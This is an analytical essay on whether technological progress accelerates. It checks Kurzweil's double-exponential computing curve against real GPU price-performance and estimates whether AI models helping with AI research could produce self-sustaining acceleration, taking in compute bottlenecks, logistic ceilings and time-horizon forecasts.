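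Bloom and colleagues raise the possibility that research productivity also fell because the industry expanded so quickly. If companies rushed to hire, many of the extra researchers may have repeated one another's work, in which case λ is below one and φ is closer to one. Another problem is that computer buyers want performance, not transistors. Joining Nordhaus's price series to Coyle and Hampton's gives average growth in V of about 0.44 a year from 1971 to 2014, somewhat faster than density. The 18-fold figure was more than 25-fold in an earlier abstract, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes.

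| Assumption | Growth in effort | Growth in output | φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18-fold rise in effort, λ = 1 | 6.8% | 35% | 0.81 |
| 25-fold rise over the same period | 7.5% | 35% | 0.79 |
| Strong duplication, λ = 0.5 | 6.8% | 35% | 0.90 |
| Output is computing power per dollar | 6.8% | 44% | 0.85 |

None of these changes brings φ to one, because φ must be below one as long as effort rose and growth didn't speed up. The measures only determine how far below. The last row is the weakest, because V did not grow steadily and better performance also required research outside the chip industry.

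In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still relied on the 2020 paper for hardware, citing it for an elasticity "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. That wording seems a little strong for chips, where the elasticity is 0.81. A modest improvement in how much computers help with chip research, adding 0.19 to the exponent, would make growth exponential without more researchers. The economy as a whole is much further from that point. For illustration, if productivity grew by 2% a year and research productivity fell by 5%, φ would be about −1.5.

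### Kurzweil's fitted curve

Kurzweil fitted his double exponential to 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, S, is:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.40, so $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations per second. The first term grows 3.4-fold per century, which makes the growth rate rise.

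| Year | S | Doubling time | S with 19.40 in place of 20.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14.5 months | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| 2005 | 4.9 × 10^10 | 13.6 months | 3.7 × 10^9 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 10.9 months | 2.6 × 10^14 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months | 2.1 × 10^15 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7.9 months | 3.0 × 10^23 |

Kurzweil derived his best-known dates from this curve. They include 2023 for $1,000 to buy a human brain's worth of computing (10^16 calculations per second), 2037 for one cent to buy the same amount, and 2049 for $1,000 to buy the equivalent of ten billion brains. He reported yearly doubling at the turn of the century, but the curve doesn't reach that pace until 2015.

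The last column of the table shows the effect of changing one constant by 5%. The value for 2000 falls by a factor of ten and the value for 2049 by a factor of almost 500. As usual with these models, the dates move much less, from 2023 to 2028 and from 2049 to 2055.

The −11.00 is a less obvious weak point. It sets the level the curve rises from in the distant past, when there were no computers to measure. If we replace it with −20.00 and change the other two numbers to 15.00 and 29.40, the curve still gives the same values for 1900 and 2000. In 1950 the two versions differ by a factor of less than nine, so it is hard to tell which is right from data on a few dozen very different machines. In 2049 they differ by a factor of about 190,000. The new curve reaches 10^16 in 2030 and 10^26 in 2066.

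The acceleration hardly affects the forecast for 2023. If growth had stayed at its 2000 rate, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2026, only about three years later. A correct forecast for 2023 would therefore have been weak evidence of acceleration. The growth rate is a better test, because under a double exponential the doubling time should have fallen below a year.

### The curve against real hardware

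Knowledge did not produce computing power in proportion between 2006 and 2022. S on Kurzweil's curve rises 56,000-fold over that period, while Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply that performance per dollar rose about 70-fold for GPUs and eightfold for the average CPU measure. The GPU trend also slowed after 2015, when Kurzweil's curve implies it should have been speeding up.

Kurzweil's later figure, an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, is much higher than these but still falls short of the curve, which gives about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. His figure probably exceeds the GPU estimate because he follows the best machines for the purpose, including AI chips that use shorter, less precise numbers. Coyle and Hampton point out that price-performance trends look similar at different precisions. Switching to a lower precision therefore gives a large one-time gain, unless designers can keep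 shortening the numbers.

Launch prices show how far the level is off. These are Nvidia's list prices for consumer graphics cards and its peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach:

| Card | Precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4070, April 2023, $599 | 32-bit | 4.9 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^16 | about 280-fold |
| RTX 5070, March 2025, $549 | 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 5.8 × 10^16 | about 1,000-fold |
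| RTX 5090, January 2025, $1,999 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.4 × 10^16 | about 1,000-fold |
| RTX 5090, January 2025, $1,999 | 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^16 | about 32-fold |

Correcting for inflation since 2005 would reduce each shortfall by less than half. The 4-bit figure is a high estimate because it assumes that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Performance per dollar rose by about 15% in the two years between the RTX 4070 and its successor, while the curve rose more than fourfold.

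Kurzweil has a partial defence, because his 2001 essay says that his values from 2000 onward assume a simpler kind of calculation, the kind a neural network needs, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary one. The formula has no step in 2000 to reflect this, so it isn't clear how to grade it. If we multiply the 32-bit figures by 100 to allow for the difference, the forecast for 2023 is too high by a factor of only about three, which is a good result for a forecast made more than twenty years earlier. By 2025 it is too high by a factor of ten, because the adjustment doesn't correct the growth rate. The 4-bit figure already uses cheaper calculations, so it shouldn't get the same adjustment.

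Computing power for ordinary calculations was already below the curve when the book appeared. Nordhaus's figures imply that $1,000 spent on a Dell PC in 2004 bought about 1.2 billion calculations per second, compared with 26 billion on the curve.

Kurzweil's forecasts for supercomputers, which ignore cost, were more accurate. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate at the time for the brain, by 2010. According to Nordhaus, the fastest machine in November 2006 ran at 2.8 × 10^14 calculations per second, and the record had been doubling about every 13 months since 1993. At that pace, the record would pass Kurzweil's level in 2013, three years later than he forecast.

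Starting from the curve's value for 2005, Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time gives 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2028 or 2029, a fairly small error in the date. But if 32-bit performance keeps improving from the RTX 5090 at the GPU rate of 2015 to 2022, the date is about 2053. Which forecast to use depends mostly on which calculations count.

The best-supported part of Kurzweil's forecast is that computing would keep improving after progress with the old method slowed. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. For AI, GPUs took over instead. These mostly flat chips do many simple calculations at once, and they kept getting cheaper to use after CPU progress had slowed greatly. But Kurzweil also expected each new paradigm to bring faster growth than the one before, and GPU growth was slower. GPU performance per dollar doubled every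 2.1 years in its better period, compared with about every year and a half for CPUs between 2000 and 2005.

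## Estimating the strength of the feedback in AI research

The chip industry had to keep adding researchers to improve chips at a steady rate, so any help they got from better computers was too weak to sustain exponential growth by itself. AI research could be different because language models already do some of it, writing code and running experiments at the companies that develop them. If better models sped up the search for better algorithms enough, progress would accelerate even without new staff or chips.

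Cunningham and colleagues turned this idea into a condition that researchers can check against data. In September 2026 they tentatively concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, but this conclusion depends on several numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well.

### The loop and its condition

The basic graph has four links, each with its own elasticity:

- Algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities (elasticity m).
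- AI capabilities raise research effort (elasticity u).
- Research effort raises the rate at which efficiency improves (elasticity r).
- Existing efficiency also affects that rate directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder (elasticity s).

Each link scales the change that reaches it, so elasticities multiply along a path. A 1% rise in efficiency therefore raises the rate of improvement by (r × u × m)% through AI capabilities. The direct link adds another s%, so the total elasticity is s + r × u × m.

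The growth rate of efficiency is its rate of improvement divided by its level. A 1% higher level lowers that ratio by 1%, so growth speeds up only if the rate of improvement rises by more than 1%. With staff, chips and training computation held fixed, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

s + rum > 1

The left-hand side is the exponent φ from the general growth equation, provided the elasticities stay constant. If s is below one, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives:

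[r/(1 − s)] × u × m > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call r/(1 − s) the return to research. It is λ/β in the earlier equation for the production of ideas, so under steady growth it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A forecaster can therefore tell whether growth speeds up without knowing r and s separately.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples each year. They estimate the growth of effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, so they assume that effort also triples each year.

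- The return to research is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.
- For m, they borrow the ECI slope for training computation, 6.5 points per logarithmic unit, which assumes that better algorithms work just like more computation.
- The condition is therefore u > 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

To meet the condition, one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet it if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

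For comparison, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released the older model, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, below the required 1. To reach 1, the engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

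Better algorithms add about 7 ECI points a year (6.5 × ln 3). At 9% per point, this raises research effort by about 86% a year, but effort has had to grow by 200% a year to keep progress steady. The companies would still have to supply the rest with more people and chips.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and research also needs computation, which faster engineers don't provide.

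### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The first row of the table gives the paper's original calibration. The other rows, which are not in the paper, change one input at a time. A value above 1 in the last column means self-sustaining acceleration.

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Observed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
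| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Research effort doubles each year instead of tripling | 10% | 9% | 0.89 |
| ECI slope of 5 instead of 6.5 | 20% | 9% | 0.43 |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
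| Human work is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |

All the growth rates for efficiency come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. Anson Ho's tenfold figure, from 2026, reverses the conclusion because it is above the break-even rate of about sevenfold a year.

The tenfold figure doesn't fit well with the other inputs, though. With an ECI slope of 6.5, it means algorithms alone add 15 points a year. Training computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which would add another 10, for a total of 25. But Opus 4.8, released more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores only 16 points higher. One pair of models from one company is a rough check, but a lower slope would fit better, and a slope of 5 brings the strength of the loop back down to 0.91.

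The table may also count AI's help twice. If some of the tenfold progress came from AI's help, research effort must have grown more than threefold, and the return to research is lower than the table assumes. For example, suppose people and chips keep growing threefold a year and the loop has a strength of 0.56. AI adds to research effort, faster progress improves AI, and the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3 times its original value. A threefold yearly gain then becomes about twelvefold, without self-sustaining acceleration.

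The last row seems a more serious challenge to the verdict. The average is 9%, but the figure could be much higher for recent models, since the early ones may have contributed almost nothing. If the whole gain came in the last nine points, the loop is already at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the figure is rising, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

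Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for u, the effect of AI capabilities on research effort. In a note for the evaluation organisation METR, two of them call this the most uncertain relationship in the model and describe the calibration as "very loose".

Their paper also suggests estimating u from spending. If a company minimises its costs, the share of its research budget spent on running AI models equals the elasticity of research effort to the amount of AI labour. According to figures derived from a 2023 study, a gain of one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model, so u is the budget share times 0.15 to 0.30. Even with the higher figure, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI models to reach the threshold, and with the lower figure no share would be enough. The 2023 figures are old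 and come from different tasks and models, but this check supports the same conclusion as the original calibration.

A strength above 1 also doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. In the tenfold row, φ − 1 is 0.18 × (1 − s). Steady growth in the past is consistent with both s = 0 and s = 0.8, but with constant elasticities and no further growth in outside inputs, efficiency would become infinite after 2.4 years if s = 0 and after 12 years if s = 0.8.

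### More research without more feedback

A company that doubles its research budget makes faster progress, but does this bring it closer to self-sustaining acceleration? Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that it need not. His model follows a small lead in AI capability, ξ, to see whether it grows or shrinks over time:

dξ/dt = v(g − σ)ξ

Here v is the current speed of progress. The realised gain, g, is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more unit of capability. It equals a, the gain that AI could provide, times χ, the fraction of that gain that remains after testing and integration into the next model. The hardness of the frontier, σ, is the proportional fall in productivity as the easier improvements run out.

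A lead grows if g is greater than σ. Burtsev calls their ratio the reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics:

R = χa/σ

The speed v multiplies both terms, so it does not affect whether R is above one. Doubling the budget doubles the rate at which a lead grows or shrinks but does not change which of the two happens, so rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification.

If capability is measured as the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, σ is 1 − s and g is rum. Burtsev's ratio is then the same as in the previous calibration, which gives a reproduction number of 0.56.

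The result depends on AI's contribution multiplying that of people. In Moravec's equation, dW/dt = 1 + V, the two contributions are added, so hiring more people weakens the feedback. When people and computers contribute equally, a 1% rise in V speeds up research by 0.5%, but with twice as many people, the same rise speeds it up by only 0.33%. Burtsev also accepts that more computation could raise the gain itself or shorten the development cycle.

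He adds a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. The delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits the speed. If R is two and the delay is six months, a lead can at most double every six months, however much the company spends.

Burtsev then simulates a research paradigm with a fixed ceiling. Progress gets harder near the ceiling, so R eventually falls below one. He uses half of the ceiling to represent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, and 80% of it to represent superintelligence. The peak values of R in the table follow from his equations:

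| Potential gain a | Peak R | Years to half the ceiling | Years to 80% of the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The dates in the table aren't forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, and no data yet determine a, χ or σ. But the table suggests that R = 1 is less of a turning point than its name implies. A loop in which R never exceeds 0.18 still brings the later date forward by 22 years. With a = 3, R is above one only between 11% and 30% of the ceiling, and only slightly, yet the date comes forward by 71 years. The dates change smoothly as the gain increases, with no jump when R reaches one.

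Measuring one company may also miss part of the feedback. Suppose each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gains 0.15 from each rival's discoveries. No company can sustain amplification alone, but the three together have a reproduction number of 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1.

### Feedback through chips and the economy

The same method works for research sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, AI can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computers. Growth keeps accelerating if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

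Chips matter a lot here because their return to research has been high, at about five based on figures for Moore's law, compared with one in the calibration for AI algorithms. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

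If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold would be only 13%. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Most of the increase in growth occurs near the threshold, for the same reason that a feedback loop of strength 0.56 multiplies growth by 2.3 and one of strength 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

The paper's most striking result is a singularity within six years, assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. AI research hasn't reached that point, so the time needed to get there must be added to the six years. Davidson and colleagues describe this as a simple simulation and note in their column that it leaves out bottlenecks.

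The model's results depend heavily on its leaving out bottlenecks. It combines tasks in the Cobb–Douglas form, in which more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. If machines do 13% of tasks and their labour increases a millionfold, output rises about sixfold, and it keeps rising as machine labour grows. If every product also needed a fixed amount of work that only people can do, output would stop rising much earlier. Davidson and colleagues show that AI can overcome this limit if it takes over new tasks fast enough, but then the forecast depends on the speed of automation as well as on the share of tasks automated today.

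*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has automated the research. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements rather than estimates from data. If they are roughly right, the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because they involve building factories and data centres.

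### Computation as a bottleneck

AI researchers need a lot of computation to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If automated researchers can't do much without more experiments, the feedback loop will weaken as the number of automated researchers grows.

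How much it weakens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (a different quantity from Burtsev's σ). This measures how easily research labour can replace computation. The table shows what happens to research effort when labour increases and computation stays fixed, assuming that the two start with equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
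| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |

Unlimited labour can at most double research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but if it is 2.58, research effort keeps growing as labour increases, because careful design and small experiments can replace large experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond by using far more computation per employee, computation and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

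They then accounted for experiments getting more expensive as models get larger. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one, so they replaced raw computation with the number of experiments a company could run at close to full size. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

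The two results imply opposite forecasts. Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers, and better algorithms let a company run more copies on the same chips. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, a software-only explosion requires a return to research above one. If it is below one, research effort hits a limit, and an explosion requires the direct elasticity s to be above one. Whitfill and Wu find such a high s implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause one.

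Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, which their second method is supposed to study. Training computation also appears on both sides of the regression, so its R² of 0.98 is not very informative. The one-third ratio is far from the estimate that experiments use nine times as much computation as final training, perhaps because the two sources define training differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't bias the first estimate, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both.

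Economists have tried to estimate the return to software research from longer histories. Erdil and colleagues surveyed several fields, and Whitfill and Wu interpret their results as mixed evidence that leaves a return above one possible. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson based their analysis of a software explosion on the same ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that software progress doesn't accelerate without additional feedback. These interpretations are compatible because a return above one is enough for acceleration only after AI has replaced the researchers.

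The calibration of ln 3/ln 3 gives a return of one, which is exactly at that threshold. If experiments make up half of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is one, the threshold rises to two. Only the estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress, which gives a return of 2.1, exceeds it.

Counting copies may also be the wrong way to measure AI labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that models that count copies imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the leading researcher Alec Radford, which is hard to believe. The paper therefore separates efficiency, which gives more labour from the same chips, from capability, which determines the share of research tasks that AI can do.

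Bottlenecks can occur within the algorithms too. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computation that stage needs, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining part.

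### Progress that depends on scale

The calibration assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training language models with and without particular improvements.

Researchers tested algorithmic improvements to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

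Most of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to larger models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

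The extrapolation is long, since the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters. But the result matters for the feedback loop because companies were increasing their training computation about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from running the same algorithms with more computation. The measured rate also depends on which older model researchers use as the baseline. Progress can look exponential relative to an LSTM and be zero relative to an early transformer.

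Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scales. In the sensitivity table, these rates give a loop of 0.21 and 0.47 respectively. The lower figure may be more relevant to a software-only explosion, in which training computation stays fixed.

They also give an extreme example in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training computation. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless the company also buys more computation.

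This limit may be weaker than the historical record suggests. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on small machines while their employers kept buying larger ones. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems might search for different algorithms and find them, but past data can't show how well that search would go.

### What the companies report

AI companies have published several signs that their models are speeding up research, but few of these signs are direct measurements of u. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Even if all that code were equally useful, and all the growth came from the 16-point rise in ECI since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would be 13% per point, slightly below the 15% threshold. Lines of code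 are also a poor measure of discovery, and AI tends to make them easier to produce.

Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers estimated. The surveys don't contradict each other, because the groups and their tools differ, but they show how uncertain the basic figure is.

Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of people. Its models from 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This measure is more relevant to the feedback loop than the amount of code written, since choosing the right experiment saves computation, but it doesn't show how much faster research becomes as a result.

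In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been at most 1% at the start, because it can't exceed 100% now. The increase is strong evidence that OpenAI finds AI labour useful. But this computation is an input to research, and if progress stayed the same, a larger input would mean a lower return. Nobody can use the figure in the calibration until OpenAI reports the current share and what the computation produced.

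In direct tests reported by companies, recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors, who need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. This result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the easy improvements run out quickly.

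In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computation (training computation times algorithmic efficiency) would speed up threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was forecasting automation rather than acceleration, and a fully automated feedback loop could still have a strength below one.

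*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better visibility into the automation of AI research as its first priority. The missing figures that would most help in estimating the strength of the feedback are the share of research spending that goes on running AI models and the extra progress that each new model brings when staff and experimental computation stay the same.

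## What logistic and other saturating models predict

Growth from a feedback loop can accelerate for a while and still level off if the amount to discover is finite. A logistic curve levels off as knowledge approaches a ceiling, K, whereas a Gompertz curve does so because its growth constant declines over time.

Sandberg gives a reason to expect a ceiling. The universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, and the remaining ones get harder to find as people discover more of them. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes the same idea in a form that translates directly into an equation: progress is proportional to the current level and to the fraction still undiscovered. That fraction is 1 − W/K, so:

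dW/dt = kW(1 − W/K)

While W is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to one and growth is exponential. The full solution takes four steps:

- Take the ratio of the known to the unknown, W/(K − W).
- Its growth rate is the growth rate of W, which is k(1 − W/K), plus the proportional rate at which K − W shrinks, which is kW/K. The two add up to k.
- The ratio therefore grows exponentially: W/(K − W) = [W0/(K − W0)] exp(kt).
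- Solve for W: W = K/[1 + (K/W0 − 1) exp(−kt)].

Suppose knowledge again starts at W0 = 1 and doubles every two years at first, but now with a ceiling of 1,000:

| Share of the ceiling | Year | Logistic | Exponential in the same year | Current doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.7 | 10 | 10.1 | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 13.6 | 100 | 111 | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 19.9 | 500 | 999 | 4 years |
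| 90% | 26.3 | 900 | 8,991 | 20 years |

The logistic falls below the exponential by a percentage almost exactly equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% when the logistic is at 1% of its ceiling, 10% when it is at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point. A 10% gap would be hard to notice in year 14, because transistor prices in Farmer and Lafond's data varied by more than that from one year to the next.

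The inflection comes at ln(K/W0 − 1)/k. Raising the ceiling K from 1,000 to 10,000 delays it by only 6.6 years, from year 19.9 to year 26.6, because knowledge takes that long to grow tenfold at the original rate. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays it by 20 years. A forecaster with a rough idea of the ceiling can therefore date the slowdown fairly well if the curve is logistic. A Gompertz curve with nearly the same ceiling has reached only 80 by year 20. Any error in K, however, carries over in full to the predicted final level.

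### Where the limit sits

In Kurzweil's model, computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), so a ceiling on knowledge flattens both. But physical or economic limits could stop computing power from rising while there is still plenty to discover. If V stopped at 1,000 times its starting level, the equation dW/dt = c2V means that knowledge would then grow by a constant amount each year, about 347 units in the running example. It would have no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

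Even then, people could buy more computers. If spending on research computation grew by 5% a year while V stayed fixed, knowledge would eventually grow by 5% a year too.

Growth in outside resources can also slow without any ceiling on knowledge or computing power. With φ at 0.81, as in the chip industry, chip density grows about five times as fast as research effort in the long run. If the growth of effort fell from 6.8% to 3.4% a year, density would eventually double every four years instead of every two. The doubling time would take about 20 years to rise from two years to three.

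| Limit | Knowledge in year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1.05 million |
| Knowledge has a ceiling of 1,000 | 506 | 970 | 999 |
| Computing power stops at 1,000 | 1,024 | 4,490 | 7,960 |
| Slower outside resources halve the growth rate from year 20 | 1,024 | 5,790 | 32,768 |

The last two rows are still close together in year 30, although knowledge grows linearly in one and exponentially in the other. Sandberg's argument about space gives a case between linear and exponential growth. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, even if it spreads at the speed of light, so growth that depends on physical resources must eventually slow to about that pace, though it never has to stop.

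### AI progress if computation grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown in computation would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has a few steps:

- The time horizon depends on training computation times algorithmic efficiency. If a 1% rise in this product lengthens the horizon by γ%, the horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rate of the two.
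- Companies improve algorithms by running experiments. Ideas get harder to find, so efficiency settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental computation.
- If companies split their computation between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of computation.

Halving the growth rate of computation therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. The adjustment takes only months, because computation grows much faster than the number of chip researchers ever did.

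The last step needs a constant, γ, which Whitfill and colleagues inferred from 2019–2025, when the horizon doubled every seven months and computation also grew steadily. They checked it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, and γ was about 0.45, somewhat below the 0.62 that Ho and colleagues' figures imply. The line bent a little at the top, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so they don't treat the result as decisive.

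The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on computation up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach the one-month horizon seven years later than on the old trend.

More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would arrive one year late, and one due four years later would arrive four years late. Diminishing returns lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as computation rises, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

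The main weakness is the assumption that only computation limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only singularity from the start. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computation would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change the result much more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind the seven-month trend, also predicts that limits on computation will slow progress somewhat, but that extra investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. It adds that AI will probably automate much of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

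The steady trend has also sped up. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, about 2.4 times as fast as a doubling every seven months, although METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. The proportional model can explain this faster trend only if growth in computation sped up by a similar factor, so the model's dates may well be too late. Slower growth in computation could still delay progress relative to the faster trend.

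### Successive S-curves

Critics of exponential forecasts often point to animals in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil accepts that any single paradigm, including Moore's law, reaches similar limits, but he expects each new paradigm to renew the growth.

Whether the S-curves add up to exponential growth depends on how much each paradigm raises the ceiling and how often a new one arrives. Suppose each ceiling is 1,000 times higher than the last. If a new paradigm arrives every 20 years, computing power doubles every two years on average. If the interval then lengthens to 30 years, the doubling time rises to three. Kurzweil claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles about every decade, which would make the logarithm of computing power grow exponentially, giving his double exponential.

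New S-curves may also need growing resources from outside. *The real cost of sequencing*, which likewise describes Moore's law as a sum of several S-curves, cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. If transistor density doubles every two years, the cost of a factory doubles each time density quadruples.

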